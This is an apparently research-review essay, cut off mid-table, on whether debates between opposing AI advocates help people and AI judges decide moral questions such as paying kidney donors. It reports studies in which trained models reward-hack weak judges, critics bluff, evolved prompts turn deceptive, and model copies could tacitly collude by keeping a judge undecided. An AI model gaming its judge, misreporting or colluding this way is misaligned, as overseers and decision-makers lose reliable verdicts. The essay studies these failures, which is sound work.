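*U* measures how much the consequences affect her answers, and *D* measures her tendency to reject harm when the consequences do not determine her answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. If she then rejects all ten acts with small benefits, both scores rise, so a person can become more sensitive to rules and to consequences at the same time.

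The two groups started with similar scores. After the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than the other group, and people who had talked with the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on *U*. A gap of 0.9 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 82 percent of the other group. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 on *D* and 0.73 on *U*.

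In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterward, everyone gave their views on 11 proposed policies. The rule-based chatbot had not discussed these policies, but it made people more rule-minded, and this was linked to lower support for ten of them, including abortion rights, compulsory military service and compulsory organ donation. The outcome-based chatbot also changed people's moral outlook, but this had no consistent effect on their policy views. Using AI to debate one moral question might therefore change how a committee's members vote on others.

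### What success can and cannot show

Suppose two hospitals have similar ethics committees, and each consults a different one of these chatbots about paying organ donors. One committee becomes convinced that buying organs breaks a moral rule, and the other that the lives saved justify it. If each committee concludes that it heard the better case because it changed its mind, at least one of them is wrong. Persuading a committee is evidence for a chatbot's position only if the chatbot would have been less likely to succeed when arguing for a mistaken one. Jones and colleagues could measure that difference because they knew the right answers. Nobody can measure it for moral theories, but both of Lyu's chatbots had large effects. If only one of the two theories is right, the chatbot arguing for the wrong one still had a large effect.

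The best reply is that both chatbots may have given people real reasons they had not considered. Someone who had thought only about how many lives an act would save might learn why it matters whether she causes a death or merely allows it, and someone who had thought only about rules might learn what harm following them could do. Both would be right to change their minds, though in opposite directions. The first experiment fits this reply, because each chatbot raised the score it was meant to raise without significantly lowering the other. People seem to have added one kind of reason without giving up another. The second experiment fits less well, because people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot were less sensitive to consequences than people who had not used a chatbot.

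Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalized the arguments rather than just going along with the chatbot. That is plausible, but people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Bad information can also have lasting effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants a month later, more than a third of the original effect remained, although about a fifth of the AI claims across their experiments were inaccurate.

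Even if the reply is right, it shows only that people responded sensibly to what they heard. A person who hears half of the relevant reasons can weigh them well and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the committee member could after hearing only one of the kidney speeches. To test whether the chatbots had supplied real reasons, an experimenter could have each group talk with the other chatbot as well. The two groups should then move closer together, since everyone would have heard both sets of reasons. If their views still depended on which chatbot they had talked with first, something other than reasons would be affecting them. Lyu and colleagues did not try this. The groups could also agree and still be wrong, because both chatbots could have left out the same important consideration.

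## Whether equally strong advocates cancel each other out

Both of Lyu's chatbots changed people's moral outlook, but nobody heard from both. Whether two equally skilled advocates would cancel each other out depends on how persuasive skill affects a judge.

### The advantage an opponent has to cancel

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much more persuasive AI is than the best human persuaders. Almost 7,000 people held text conversations with an AI or a person, without being told which. In most of the studies, the persuader argued for an assigned position on one of ten British policy questions, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The AI systems moved people 4.6 to 6.0 points further than world-championship debaters did, depending on the estimate.

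After the debaters practiced with a coaching tool that let them argue against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, the AI still led by 4.1 points. This lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and it waited about a minute and a half before each one instead of less than a second.

These limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up.

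Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But an ethics committee that votes the same afternoon would decide before the effects had faded.

Although many people took part in several conversations, each conversation had only one persuader, so the results show how large the advantage is but not what happens when two such persuaders meet. If skill is mostly the ability to supply many claims quickly, two equal AIs would probably supply about 37 each, and neither would gain an advantage by making more claims. But the judge would then face about 74 claims, far more than she could check.

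### A simple model of the judge

A toy model with made-up numbers helps to separate what might happen. Let *P* be the chance that the judge sides with paying kidney donors. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that she does divided by the chance that she doesn't:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b+r+d$$

Here *b* is her prior lean toward payment, *r* is how far the reasons for payment outweigh the reasons against it, and *d* is how much more the rhetoric for payment moves her than the rhetoric against it. If the total is zero, she is equally likely to decide for or against payment, and if it is positive, she is more likely to decide for it.

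Suppose the judge has no prior lean (*b* = 0) and the better reasons are against payment (*r* = −0.5). Without any rhetoric, payment wins 38 percent of the time. Now suppose each unit of an advocate's skill adds 0.4 to its own side. A lone advocate for payment with a skill of 5 adds 2 to the total, which raises the chance to 82 percent. A lone opponent with the same skill lowers it to 8 percent, so the choice of which side the adviser argues largely determines the verdict. If two equally skilled advocates speak, one for each side, their rhetoric cancels out at any skill level and the chance returns to 38 percent, which is what people hope for from debate.

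But rhetoric may work better for one side. Perhaps pity for a named patient moves this judge more than pity for an unnamed debtor, so each unit of skill adds 0.6 for payment but still only 0.4 against. The difference *d* is then 0.2 times the advocates' skill. Payment wins 43 percent of the time at a skill of 1 and 62 percent at a skill of 5. Beyond a skill of 2.5, the side with the worse reasons usually wins, even though the advocates are equally skilled. Debate still helps, because a lone advocate for payment with a skill of 5 would have won 92 percent of the time. The opponent removes two-thirds of that advocate's push, measured in log-odds, but the remaining third is enough to reverse the likely verdict.

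Skill can also make reasons harder to see, for example when each side buries the other's best point under dozens of minor ones. We can represent this by dividing *r* by the advocates' skill, assuming that their rhetoric cancels, and giving the judge a prior lean of 0.4 toward payment. The judge then favors payment 48 percent of the time at a skill of 1 and 57 percent at a skill of 5. As skill grows, the chance approaches 60 percent, its value before the debate. Highly skilled advocates therefore leave the judge with about the same opinion she started with, but she now believes that it has survived a test.

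| Skill of both advocates | Rhetoric cancels | Rhetoric works better for payment | Skill hides the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 38% | 62% | 57% |
| 10 | 38% | 82% | 59% |

An experimenter could find out which column describes real judges by raising both advocates' skill in equal steps while keeping the question the same. If the verdicts don't change, the rhetoric cancels out. If they do, the experimenter can remove a real reason and see whether the judges notice. Suppose a change in the policy removes the whole advantage of the case against payment, so that *r* goes from −0.5 to 0. At a skill of 5, the chance of a verdict for payment should rise from 62 to 73 percent if the judges are biased toward payment, but only from 57 to 60 percent if they have lost sight of the reasons.

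Comparing judges who lean in opposite directions is less conclusive. If the advocates' skill hides the reasons, those judges should move further apart, each toward the side she already favored. But the same would happen if rhetoric were most persuasive when it supported what they already believed.

Even if the verdicts stayed the same, that would not show that the judges are right. In the model, *r* is the weight the judge gives to the reasons, which may not be the weight they deserve. If she underrates exploitation, perfectly matched advocates will not correct that mistake.

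### What economists have proved about competing advocates

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when people with an interest in a decision will reveal what they know. They considered a decision-maker who depends on parties that know all the relevant facts. The parties may withhold facts but cannot lie, because she can verify whatever they report.

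A shrewd decision-maker may need only one interested party to get the facts. Suppose some clinics do not publish their survival rates, and she assumes that each of them has the rate typical of silent clinics. Any silent clinic with a better rate then gains by publishing it. That lowers the typical rate among those still silent, which gives the best of them a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst clinic has nothing to gain. A naive decision-maker, who takes every report at face value, lacks this protection. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can protect her if the parties' interests conflict enough that, whenever she is about to make the wrong choice, some party gains from showing her the facts that would correct her. This result is about the best theoretical support for the idea that opposition cancels persuasive advantage, because it requires so little skill from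 the judge.

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who will look for the facts. In their model, a decision-maker must choose between two opposite changes and leaving things as they are. Finding evidence takes effort, and she can reward investigators only according to what she decides. She changes nothing when the evidence is strong on both sides or when there is none, so a single person investigating both sides gets the same reward in either case. Having found evidence for one change, that person would lose the reward by finding equally good evidence for the other, and so has a reason to stop looking or to hide it. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, both keep looking.

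A single AI that writes every steelmanned brief is in the same position as that lone investigator if its developer cannot tell a thorough search from a lazy one. But the argument for separate advocates is probably weaker for AI than for human lawyers, because searching takes an AI little effort and a developer can order more of it directly, for instance by running the same search fifty times.

In a more general but less encouraging result, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition can increase or reduce the amount of information revealed. In their model, the advocates start out knowing no more than the judge and choose what to find out for her, much as a drug company chooses which trial to run. Whatever the advocates want, competition never leaves her less informed than collusion would if, roughly, each advocate can supply any missing information on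 its own, regardless of what the others do. If that condition fails, competition can leave her less informed.

People seem to reveal more when they compete. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that compared one sender of information with two rivals who sent information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two rivals revealed more than the single sender.

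### Why moral appeals may not follow these results

Milgrom and Roberts's result relies on facts that the judge can verify. The judge can check the number of living donors in Israel, but not the claim that selling a kidney degrades the seller.

Silence is also harder to interpret in a moral argument. A clinic that publishes no survival rate must still have one, so the judge can suspect that the rate is bad. But if the advocate for payment never mentions dignity, the reason may be that dignity weakens its case or that dignity seemed irrelevant. The judge may also miss the omission, because she has no complete list of moral considerations to check the argument against.

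The economists' models assume that the judge remembers everything she hears and draws the right conclusion from it, so an opponent can add to what she knows but cannot subtract from it. The assumption of perfect memory fits AI debate worst. A real judge may hear an excellent reason and lose track of it among the other 73 claims, so an opponent that cannot answer the reason can still defeat it by changing the subject often enough. Skilled advocates might hide reasons in this way, and a theory that assumes perfect judges cannot account for it.

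The theories are more useful for predicting what the advocates will do. If the committee member is about to vote for payment without considering debtors, the opposing advocate has a strong motive to bring them up, whether or not the member can verify that their plight matters.

### Competing frames in politics

Political scientists have studied how people respond to opposing appeals to values. A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. If a hate group asks to hold a rally, one frame might stress free speech and another public safety. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people different mixtures of frames about such a rally and about a plan to limit urban growth. Other people had first rated how effective each frame was, so the researchers could match strong frames against strong or weak ones.

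A strong frame on its own changed people's opinions. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely canceled out, leaving people with opinions close to those of people who had seen neither. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, the strong one prevailed, even if the weak one was repeated. Sometimes a weak frame even pushed people toward the other side. In later experiments, published in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when time passed between opposing frames, most people gave more weight to the one they had seen last. A committee that hears one advocate a week after the other may therefore lose the benefit of hearing both.

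These results are encouraging for debate, but they fit two columns of the table. Opposing frames should cancel out and return people to the opinions they started with if the frames contain about equally good reasons and equally effective rhetoric. The same should happen if each frame distracts people from the other's reasons. Chong and Druckman's comparison with people who saw no frames doesn't show which of these happened. They also measured a frame's strength by how effective people found it, so their results show that a frame people find compelling beats one they don't, but not that the better reason wins.

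An AI would also rarely write a weak frame by accident. Political campaigns often differ in skill and money, and much of the framing research is about such unequal contests. Two equally capable AIs should mostly pit strong frames against strong ones, which is where Chong and Druckman found the most cancellation. But they used only a few short frames, so their readers never had to keep track of dozens of claims.

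### AI judges and opposing lawyers

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on disputes that resemble moral questions in that experts disagree about the answer. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four AI models were told to be honest and wrote arguments of at most 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then each read the facts and two opposing arguments by different models and chose a winner.

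Each model argued for both sides equally often on average, so an advocate that kept winning must have won because of how it argued, not because it had the better cases. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the most and least persuasive advocates met, the stronger one won between 63 and 91 percent of the time. A modest difference in skill between two advocates can therefore change the outcome of many hard cases.

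Stronger advocates won even though every advocate had the same 300-word limit, which also qualifies the finding that AI persuades people mainly by volume. Making more arguments did not reliably help either. The number of arguments clearly mattered for eight judges, five of whom favored the advocate who made more and three the advocate who made fewer. Skill seems to include more than speed and length, at least when the judge is an AI.

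Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally persuasive, and each won about half the time. This even split follows from how Suttle and Lillis measure skill, so it doesn't show that the advocates cancelled each other out. They measure how persuadable a judge is by how much more often one advocate wins than the other, which means two equally successful advocates give a score of zero by definition. A judge who tossed a coin would get the same score as one who ignored all rhetoric and weighed every reason perfectly.

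Further trials showed that this is a practical problem. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments in debates between the most and least persuasive advocates. They also asked each judge to decide without any arguments and then showed it a single argument for the opposite verdict.

| AI judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after one opposing argument |
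|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

The columns other than win rate suggest that GPT-5 nano could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, although its win rates alone make it look like the most independent of the four judges. It followed almost any argument it heard alone, and when it heard two, its choice depended heavily on their order. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.1 usually kept to their own view of the case. A designer who knew only that neither advocate had an edge could not have told these judges apart.

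Claude Sonnet changed its verdict 55 percent of the time when it saw that verdict followed by a user's argument against it, compared with 11 percent when it saw the same kind of argument without that history. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. This result favors debate over a lone adviser, because the judge cannot agree with two opposing advocates at once, which largely removes the problem.

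Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate the content of the arguments from their style. They had a model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Content therefore affects AI judges' decisions, though this result doesn't show how much. Style, or something else that people don't value, may also affect them. Two law graduates who compared arguments for the same side both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. But neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

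### The experiment that seems to be missing

There appears to be no published experiment in which people decide a moral question after hearing two strong AI advocates argue opposite sides. Researchers have tested people as judges of opposing AIs on factual questions, and have tested AI judges on moral questions. Experiments that asked people moral questions have mostly used one AI at a time.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment on one-sided persuasion. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed. The average shifts were between about 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and they were larger two weeks later. The neutral chatbot had no effect. People did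 not notice that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated the two as equally convincing. People cannot correct for persuasion they do not notice, which strengthens the case for an opposing advocate. But the experiment did not include one, so it cannot show whether an opponent would have helped.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), older people judged two versions of the runaway-trolley dilemma and then received an AI's argument against their answers. The researchers had prepared arguments for both sides of each dilemma, so they could have shown everyone both. That would have been a small step toward testing debate, though still without rebuttals.

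A direct test could build on the experiment with 53 people by adding a second chatbot that pushes the other way. If people then ended up near the neutral group, that would be encouraging, but it would leave the same doubt as the framing experiments. Researchers would also have to vary the chatbots' skill and remove an important reason from some of the scenarios. Until someone does this, researchers can only guess from related evidence whether opposition cancels AI's advantage on moral questions. The framing experiments make substantial cancellation plausible but give no reason to expect it to be complete.

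### When one company supplies both advocates

The easiest way to get two equally skilled advocates is to use the same AI model for both sides, but this creates other problems, which researchers have hardly tested.

Advocates can share blind spots. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of missing an important objection to paying kidney donors, such as that the same money might save more lives if the health service spent it on preventing kidney disease. The advocate for payment will not raise this objection, because doing so would weaken its case. Adding a second opponent built on an unrelated model would cut the chance that both opponents miss it to 9 percent, if their oversights are independent. With a second copy of the same model, the chance might stay close to 30 percent, because whatever in its training led one copy to overlook the objection would probably affect the other. Models from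 different companies learn from much of the same text, so the figure for them is probably between 9 and 30 percent.

Two copies might also leave out the same things because doing so raises both their scores. They would not need to communicate, since each could expect the other to act as it does. If one advocate's gain is always the other's loss, as in the 2018 proposal, no omission can benefit both. But under some scoring rules, both can gain. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, each advocate's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its answer. With logarithms to base 2, a judge who stays at 50 percent gives each advocate −1. A judge who ends at 90 percent gives the winner about −0.15 and the loser about −3.32, an average of −1.74. Two advocates that were equally likely to win would therefore both score higher, on average, by keeping the judge undecided.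 Nobody has reported advocates learning to do this. A designer can remove the incentive by using the probability itself as each advocate's score, since the two scores then always add up to one.

The link also doesn't hold when the judge may reject both answers. That option protects her from a badly chosen pair of answers, but it gives both advocates a reason not to mention any third policy she might prefer, such as covering donors' lost wages, so someone else has to raise it.

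The company that supplies the model has more influence than either advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use the most persuasive AI, power may pass to whoever builds and controls it, even if everyone has equal access. The supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for, and it could make them slightly better at arguing for some positions than others. In the toy model, the judge's bias made rhetoric work better for the side arguing for payment, but a supplier could create the same advantage even with an unbiased judge.

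An auditor would have trouble detecting a small tilt. Suppose the case for payment wins 43 percent of debates with a tilted system and would win 38 percent with a fair one. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor would need about 1,500 debates from each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also need a system known to be fair for comparison, and for a moral question there is no obvious way to get one.

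A supplier could also set up a debate that one side is meant to lose. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a study of 480 people in Japan, which examined conversations with a persuader agent and a second AI agent that could raise counterarguments. As the title indicates, people tended to adopt the persuader's view when the second agent did. An opponent that resists at first and then concedes might therefore help the case for payment more than having no opponent would. Chong and Druckman's finding that weak frames can backfire also suggests this. A debate format doesn't protect the committee if someone has chosen a weak opponent, and the committee may trust the result more because it heard both sides.

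Taking the advocates from two competing companies would make them less likely to coordinate in favor of one side. One of the two will usually be more persuasive, though, and in the trials by Suttle and Lillis this difference decided many cases. The committee could deal with this by holding the debate twice, before two similar panels, with the models switching sides for the second debate. If payment wins when the stronger model defends it and loses when the stronger model attacks it, the panels are probably responding to the advocate instead of the case. If payment wins both times, the gap in skill doesn't explain the result, but a bias that the panels share or an objection that both models missed still could.

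## What happens when advocates are trained to win

The advocates in most of these experiments were general-purpose AI models that researchers had told to argue one side. In the 2018 proposal, developers would also train the advocates on the results of many debates, and that training would determine what the advocates become good at.

### How self-play training works

In self-play training, a model practices against itself. A developer who wanted better advocates for moral questions could do it like this:

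1. Make two copies of a model and have one argue for paying kidney donors and the other against.
2. Let them debate, and have a judge pick the winner. The judge is usually another AI, because training takes far more verdicts than people could give.
3. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write speeches like the winner's and less likely to write speeches like the loser's.
4. Repeat with two copies of the adjusted model, so that the opponent improves too.

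Nobody tells the model which features of a winning speech to copy. Suppose it opens a share *p* of its speeches with a patient's story, and a speech with the story beats one without it 60 percent of the time. If the developer pairs speeches at random and trains the model to imitate only the winners, the share in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6.$$

The first term covers pairs in which both speeches have the story, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. A habit that starts in 10 percent of speeches reaches 43 percent after ten rounds and 85 percent after twenty. The formula depends only on how often the story wins, so training spreads the habit equally fast whether the story wins by helping the judge understand what dialysis is like or by distracting her from the debtors who might sell a kidney.

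Training advocates to win has made judges more accurate when questions have known answers and the judge can check quotations, so good habits seem to win often enough under those conditions. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this by evolving written instructions for advocates instead of training the models. They kept either the instructions that won the most debates or those that best helped the judge find the truth. On new questions, judges were at least as accurate with the instructions selected for winning. But in an example run, instructions to deceive overtook instructions to argue rationally in the last two of 20 generations.

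Training models to win votes can also increase disinformation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write campaign statements that would win votes from 20 simulated voters, all played by one AI with different personas. The trained models won 52 to 55 percent of contests against their untrained versions. The share of their statements that contained disinformation rose by about a quarter, from 5–6 percent to 6–7 percent, despite instructions to stay truthful. However, one of the models spread less disinformation after similar training on social media posts. The competing models also never responded to each other's statements, so neither could point out the other's falsehoods.

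### Training with an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model in training exploits its judge less when it has an opponent. A Google DeepMind model acted as both solver, writing solutions to competition mathematics problems, and critic, arguing that those solutions were wrong. The judge, a weaker model that did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, for example, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic, rewarding it only for the judge's approval. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

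Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The solver had learned to win approval without being right, and the judge's checks had become shorter and more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

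Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with this judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, accuracy held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. Training with the rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge and a critic had produced. The critic often bluffed, and the solver's rebuttals became more aggressive, but the judge seemed to go back to checking the mathematics. A person judging two AIs far more capable than she is may resemble the weakened judge, in which case rebuttals might help her more than the experiments by Parrish and Elasky suggest.

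These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early trials with no limit, the critic soon won almost every debate because long critiques swayed the judge. The researchers therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

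The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, despite the instruction, because its score rose only when the solver's fell. A developer who asks advocates for the strongest honest case but rewards them for winning should expect something similar. Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict was difficult because, although the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, it was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

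In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they tolerate a critic that lies. As in the 2018 proposal, they plan to use only the solver's first answer, so the critic's behavior matters only through its effect on the solver. But the committee member would also read the critic's bluffs. Kenton and colleagues also warn that value judgments may differ from mathematics. Without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are only plausible or flattering.

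### Rewarding good moral arguments

A developer could instead reward a model for arguing well, hoping that this will also make it judge better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a test of this idea at Google DeepMind, the closest experiment so far to training an advocate on moral questions.

The 156 dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. One example of the kind of dilemma sought is a man with no money who must decide whether to steal bread for a starving child. A logic program confirmed that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma, which ruled out an easy compromise. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty.

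For each dilemma and position, the model wrote eight arguments. It then compared every pair itself on 15 qualities covering logic, rhetoric and the handling of objections. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners. All eight arguments came from the same ethical position, and no opposing advocate replied to any of them.

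The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated. When it preferred the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with people's ratings 78.5 percent of the time, and 93.3 percent for the pairs whose ratings differed most. So if training on its verdicts failed to improve its moral judgment, the reason was probably not an obvious inability to recognize a good argument.

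The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from other sources.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

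The first row shows a large improvement in invariance. The second row comes from 1,391 posts by people seeking advice, each shown to the model once from the writer's side and once from the other party's. If the model sides with the narrator both times, its judgments of who was right are inconsistent, and training barely changed how often this happened. After training, the model was more likely to accept the assumptions in a question and less likely to identify a fable's moral.

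The third row is less certain than the others because the model scored its own answers on framing. A larger model scored the answers much more strictly, marking 54.3 percent as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6 percent afterward. Both models' scores show that the problem grew, though they differ on how common it was.

Suppose the committee member asks, "How do I convince my colleagues to stop exploiting desperate people?" The question assumes that paying donors is exploitation, which is what the committee is supposed to decide. The trained model would be somewhat more likely to accept that assumption. It would also give firmer advice, since its share of hedged replies, by its own scoring, fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent.

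### From "because" to "must"

The model used "must" and "should" more often on its second pass through the dilemmas than on its first, an increase of about one standard deviation, and used "because", "though" and "even if" less often. On the kidney question, an argument that began as "payment may wrong poor donors because they have no good alternative" might become "the committee must protect poor donors". The second version sounds more decisive but omits the reason.

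The reward explains much of this shift. Of the language features that changed consistently, "must" and "should" were the most strongly linked to winning a comparison. The shift appeared under all five ethical positions, so the model seems to have learned a tone instead of a moral theory. It used fewer Kantian terms even when arguing as a Kantian. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so the tone was not simply dogmatic.

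De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, which is usually the one in the question. They did not test this explanation directly, but a comparison without training fits it. When they put four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's instructions, its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1 percent of the time, and it sided with the narrator less. But, as with training, it also accepted the user's framing more often, in 29 percent of its answers.

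The researchers trained one small model, once in each of three ways. One variation on the main experiment used invented dilemmas, and the other let training shape the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. Both reproduced the main result: the model's verdicts became more consistent, but its moral judgment didn't improve. The model was always its own judge, so the experiment can't show whether a separate judge would have rewarded the same tone. It also measured only the model's own verdicts, not its effect on a person. The researchers warn that the method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. An advocate with an assigned side is asked to do exactly that, so a debate needs some way to expose weak rationalizations.

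### Whether an opponent would help on moral questions

The two Google DeepMind studies differ in subject, model, judge and whether there was an opponent, so comparing them can't show what an opponent would have changed in the moral study. The mathematics study gives some reason to think an opponent limits exploitation when answers can be checked. The moral study shows that rewarding a model for arguments it considers good can fail to improve its moral judgment. Nobody seems to have trained a model on moral questions with an opponent that replies.

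An opposing advocate might well help with the failure that got worse, because it would gain by pointing out that the committee member's question treats payment as exploitation before anyone has shown it. But the mathematics critic also gained by inventing flaws, even though the judge could compare its accusations with the written solution. The accusation that an argument "ignores human dignity" is harder to check, so a critic might learn to make it against every argument.

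A developer would also struggle to notice if moral training went wrong, because moral questions have no answer key. The tests with fables and retold disputes partly make up for this, but a model could pass both and still answer a moral question about kidneys wrongly.

### What a developer can do

One option is to train advocates only on questions with checkable answers, including factual ones that come up in moral debates. The developer could reward an advocate for showing that its opponent had misreported the study by Gill and colleagues, for example, but not for winning the argument about exploitation. Even a few checkable questions may help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on a judge's approval of its answers to school mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy eventually collapsed. Giving the judge the true answer to 1 percent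 of the problems largely prevented this. But the other 99 percent were problems of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that checkable facts would protect training on moral questions.

Training on factual questions can also teach habits that carry over to moral debates. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge transferred to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that this is because a judge makes similar errors on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. An advocate that learns in factual debates that judges like confidence could use confidence to persuade them on the kidney question too. The developer therefore needs to penalize unsupported confidence during training on checkable questions, and can do so when a confident advocate turns out to be wrong.

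Another option is to vary the judges, so that a trick that works on one of them earns less reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different AI judges, and its scores on a medical test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge. Averaging two judges gave 0.307, worse than using the better one alone. Discarding the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347.

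That method suits medicine better than morality. Informed people disagree about paying donors, so discarding every argument that divides the judges could leave only the easy moral questions. Agreement among the judges would not prove much either, because averaging does not remove errors they all share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. In the experiments by Rentschler and Roberts, averaging four judges did not prevent the collapse, because the model found tricks that worked on most of them. Using a stronger judge would not fully solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against one judge could learn to deceive stronger ones as well.

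The most cautious option is not to train advocates on moral verdicts. AI systems already out-persuade championship debaters, so an ethics committee needs advocates that find real errors and omissions more than it needs ones that are better at winning. Developers can teach this skill on questions with checkable answers. Avoiding moral verdicts seems the best default until someone shows that training advocates against each other on moral questions improves more than their win rate. The advocates still won't be neutral, because most chatbots have already learned from human ratings, which probably reward some of the same habits that training on moral verdicts would.

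## How order, framing and style move human judges

Advocates trained to win will learn whatever persuades their judge, so it matters what persuades people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side of a debate a persuasive technique and measured how far verdicts moved toward that side. Each of the 369 participants judged one of 68 debates between AI advocates about a detective story.

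### Adding a technique to one side

In one of the four stories, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One advocate accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet. The other accuses an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. For each story, the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious, so the wrong answer was tempting.

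The judges read six speeches instead of the story. In them, each advocate presented facts, argued for its accusation and then rebutted the other's. The advocates could interpret the facts in the story but not invent new ones.

Liu and colleagues first produced a plain debate for each story, then made 16 altered versions of it. In each version, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques. The side accusing the real culprit used each technique as often as the other side did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

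| Technique | What the advocate did | Estimated shift toward its side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from its opening speech | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
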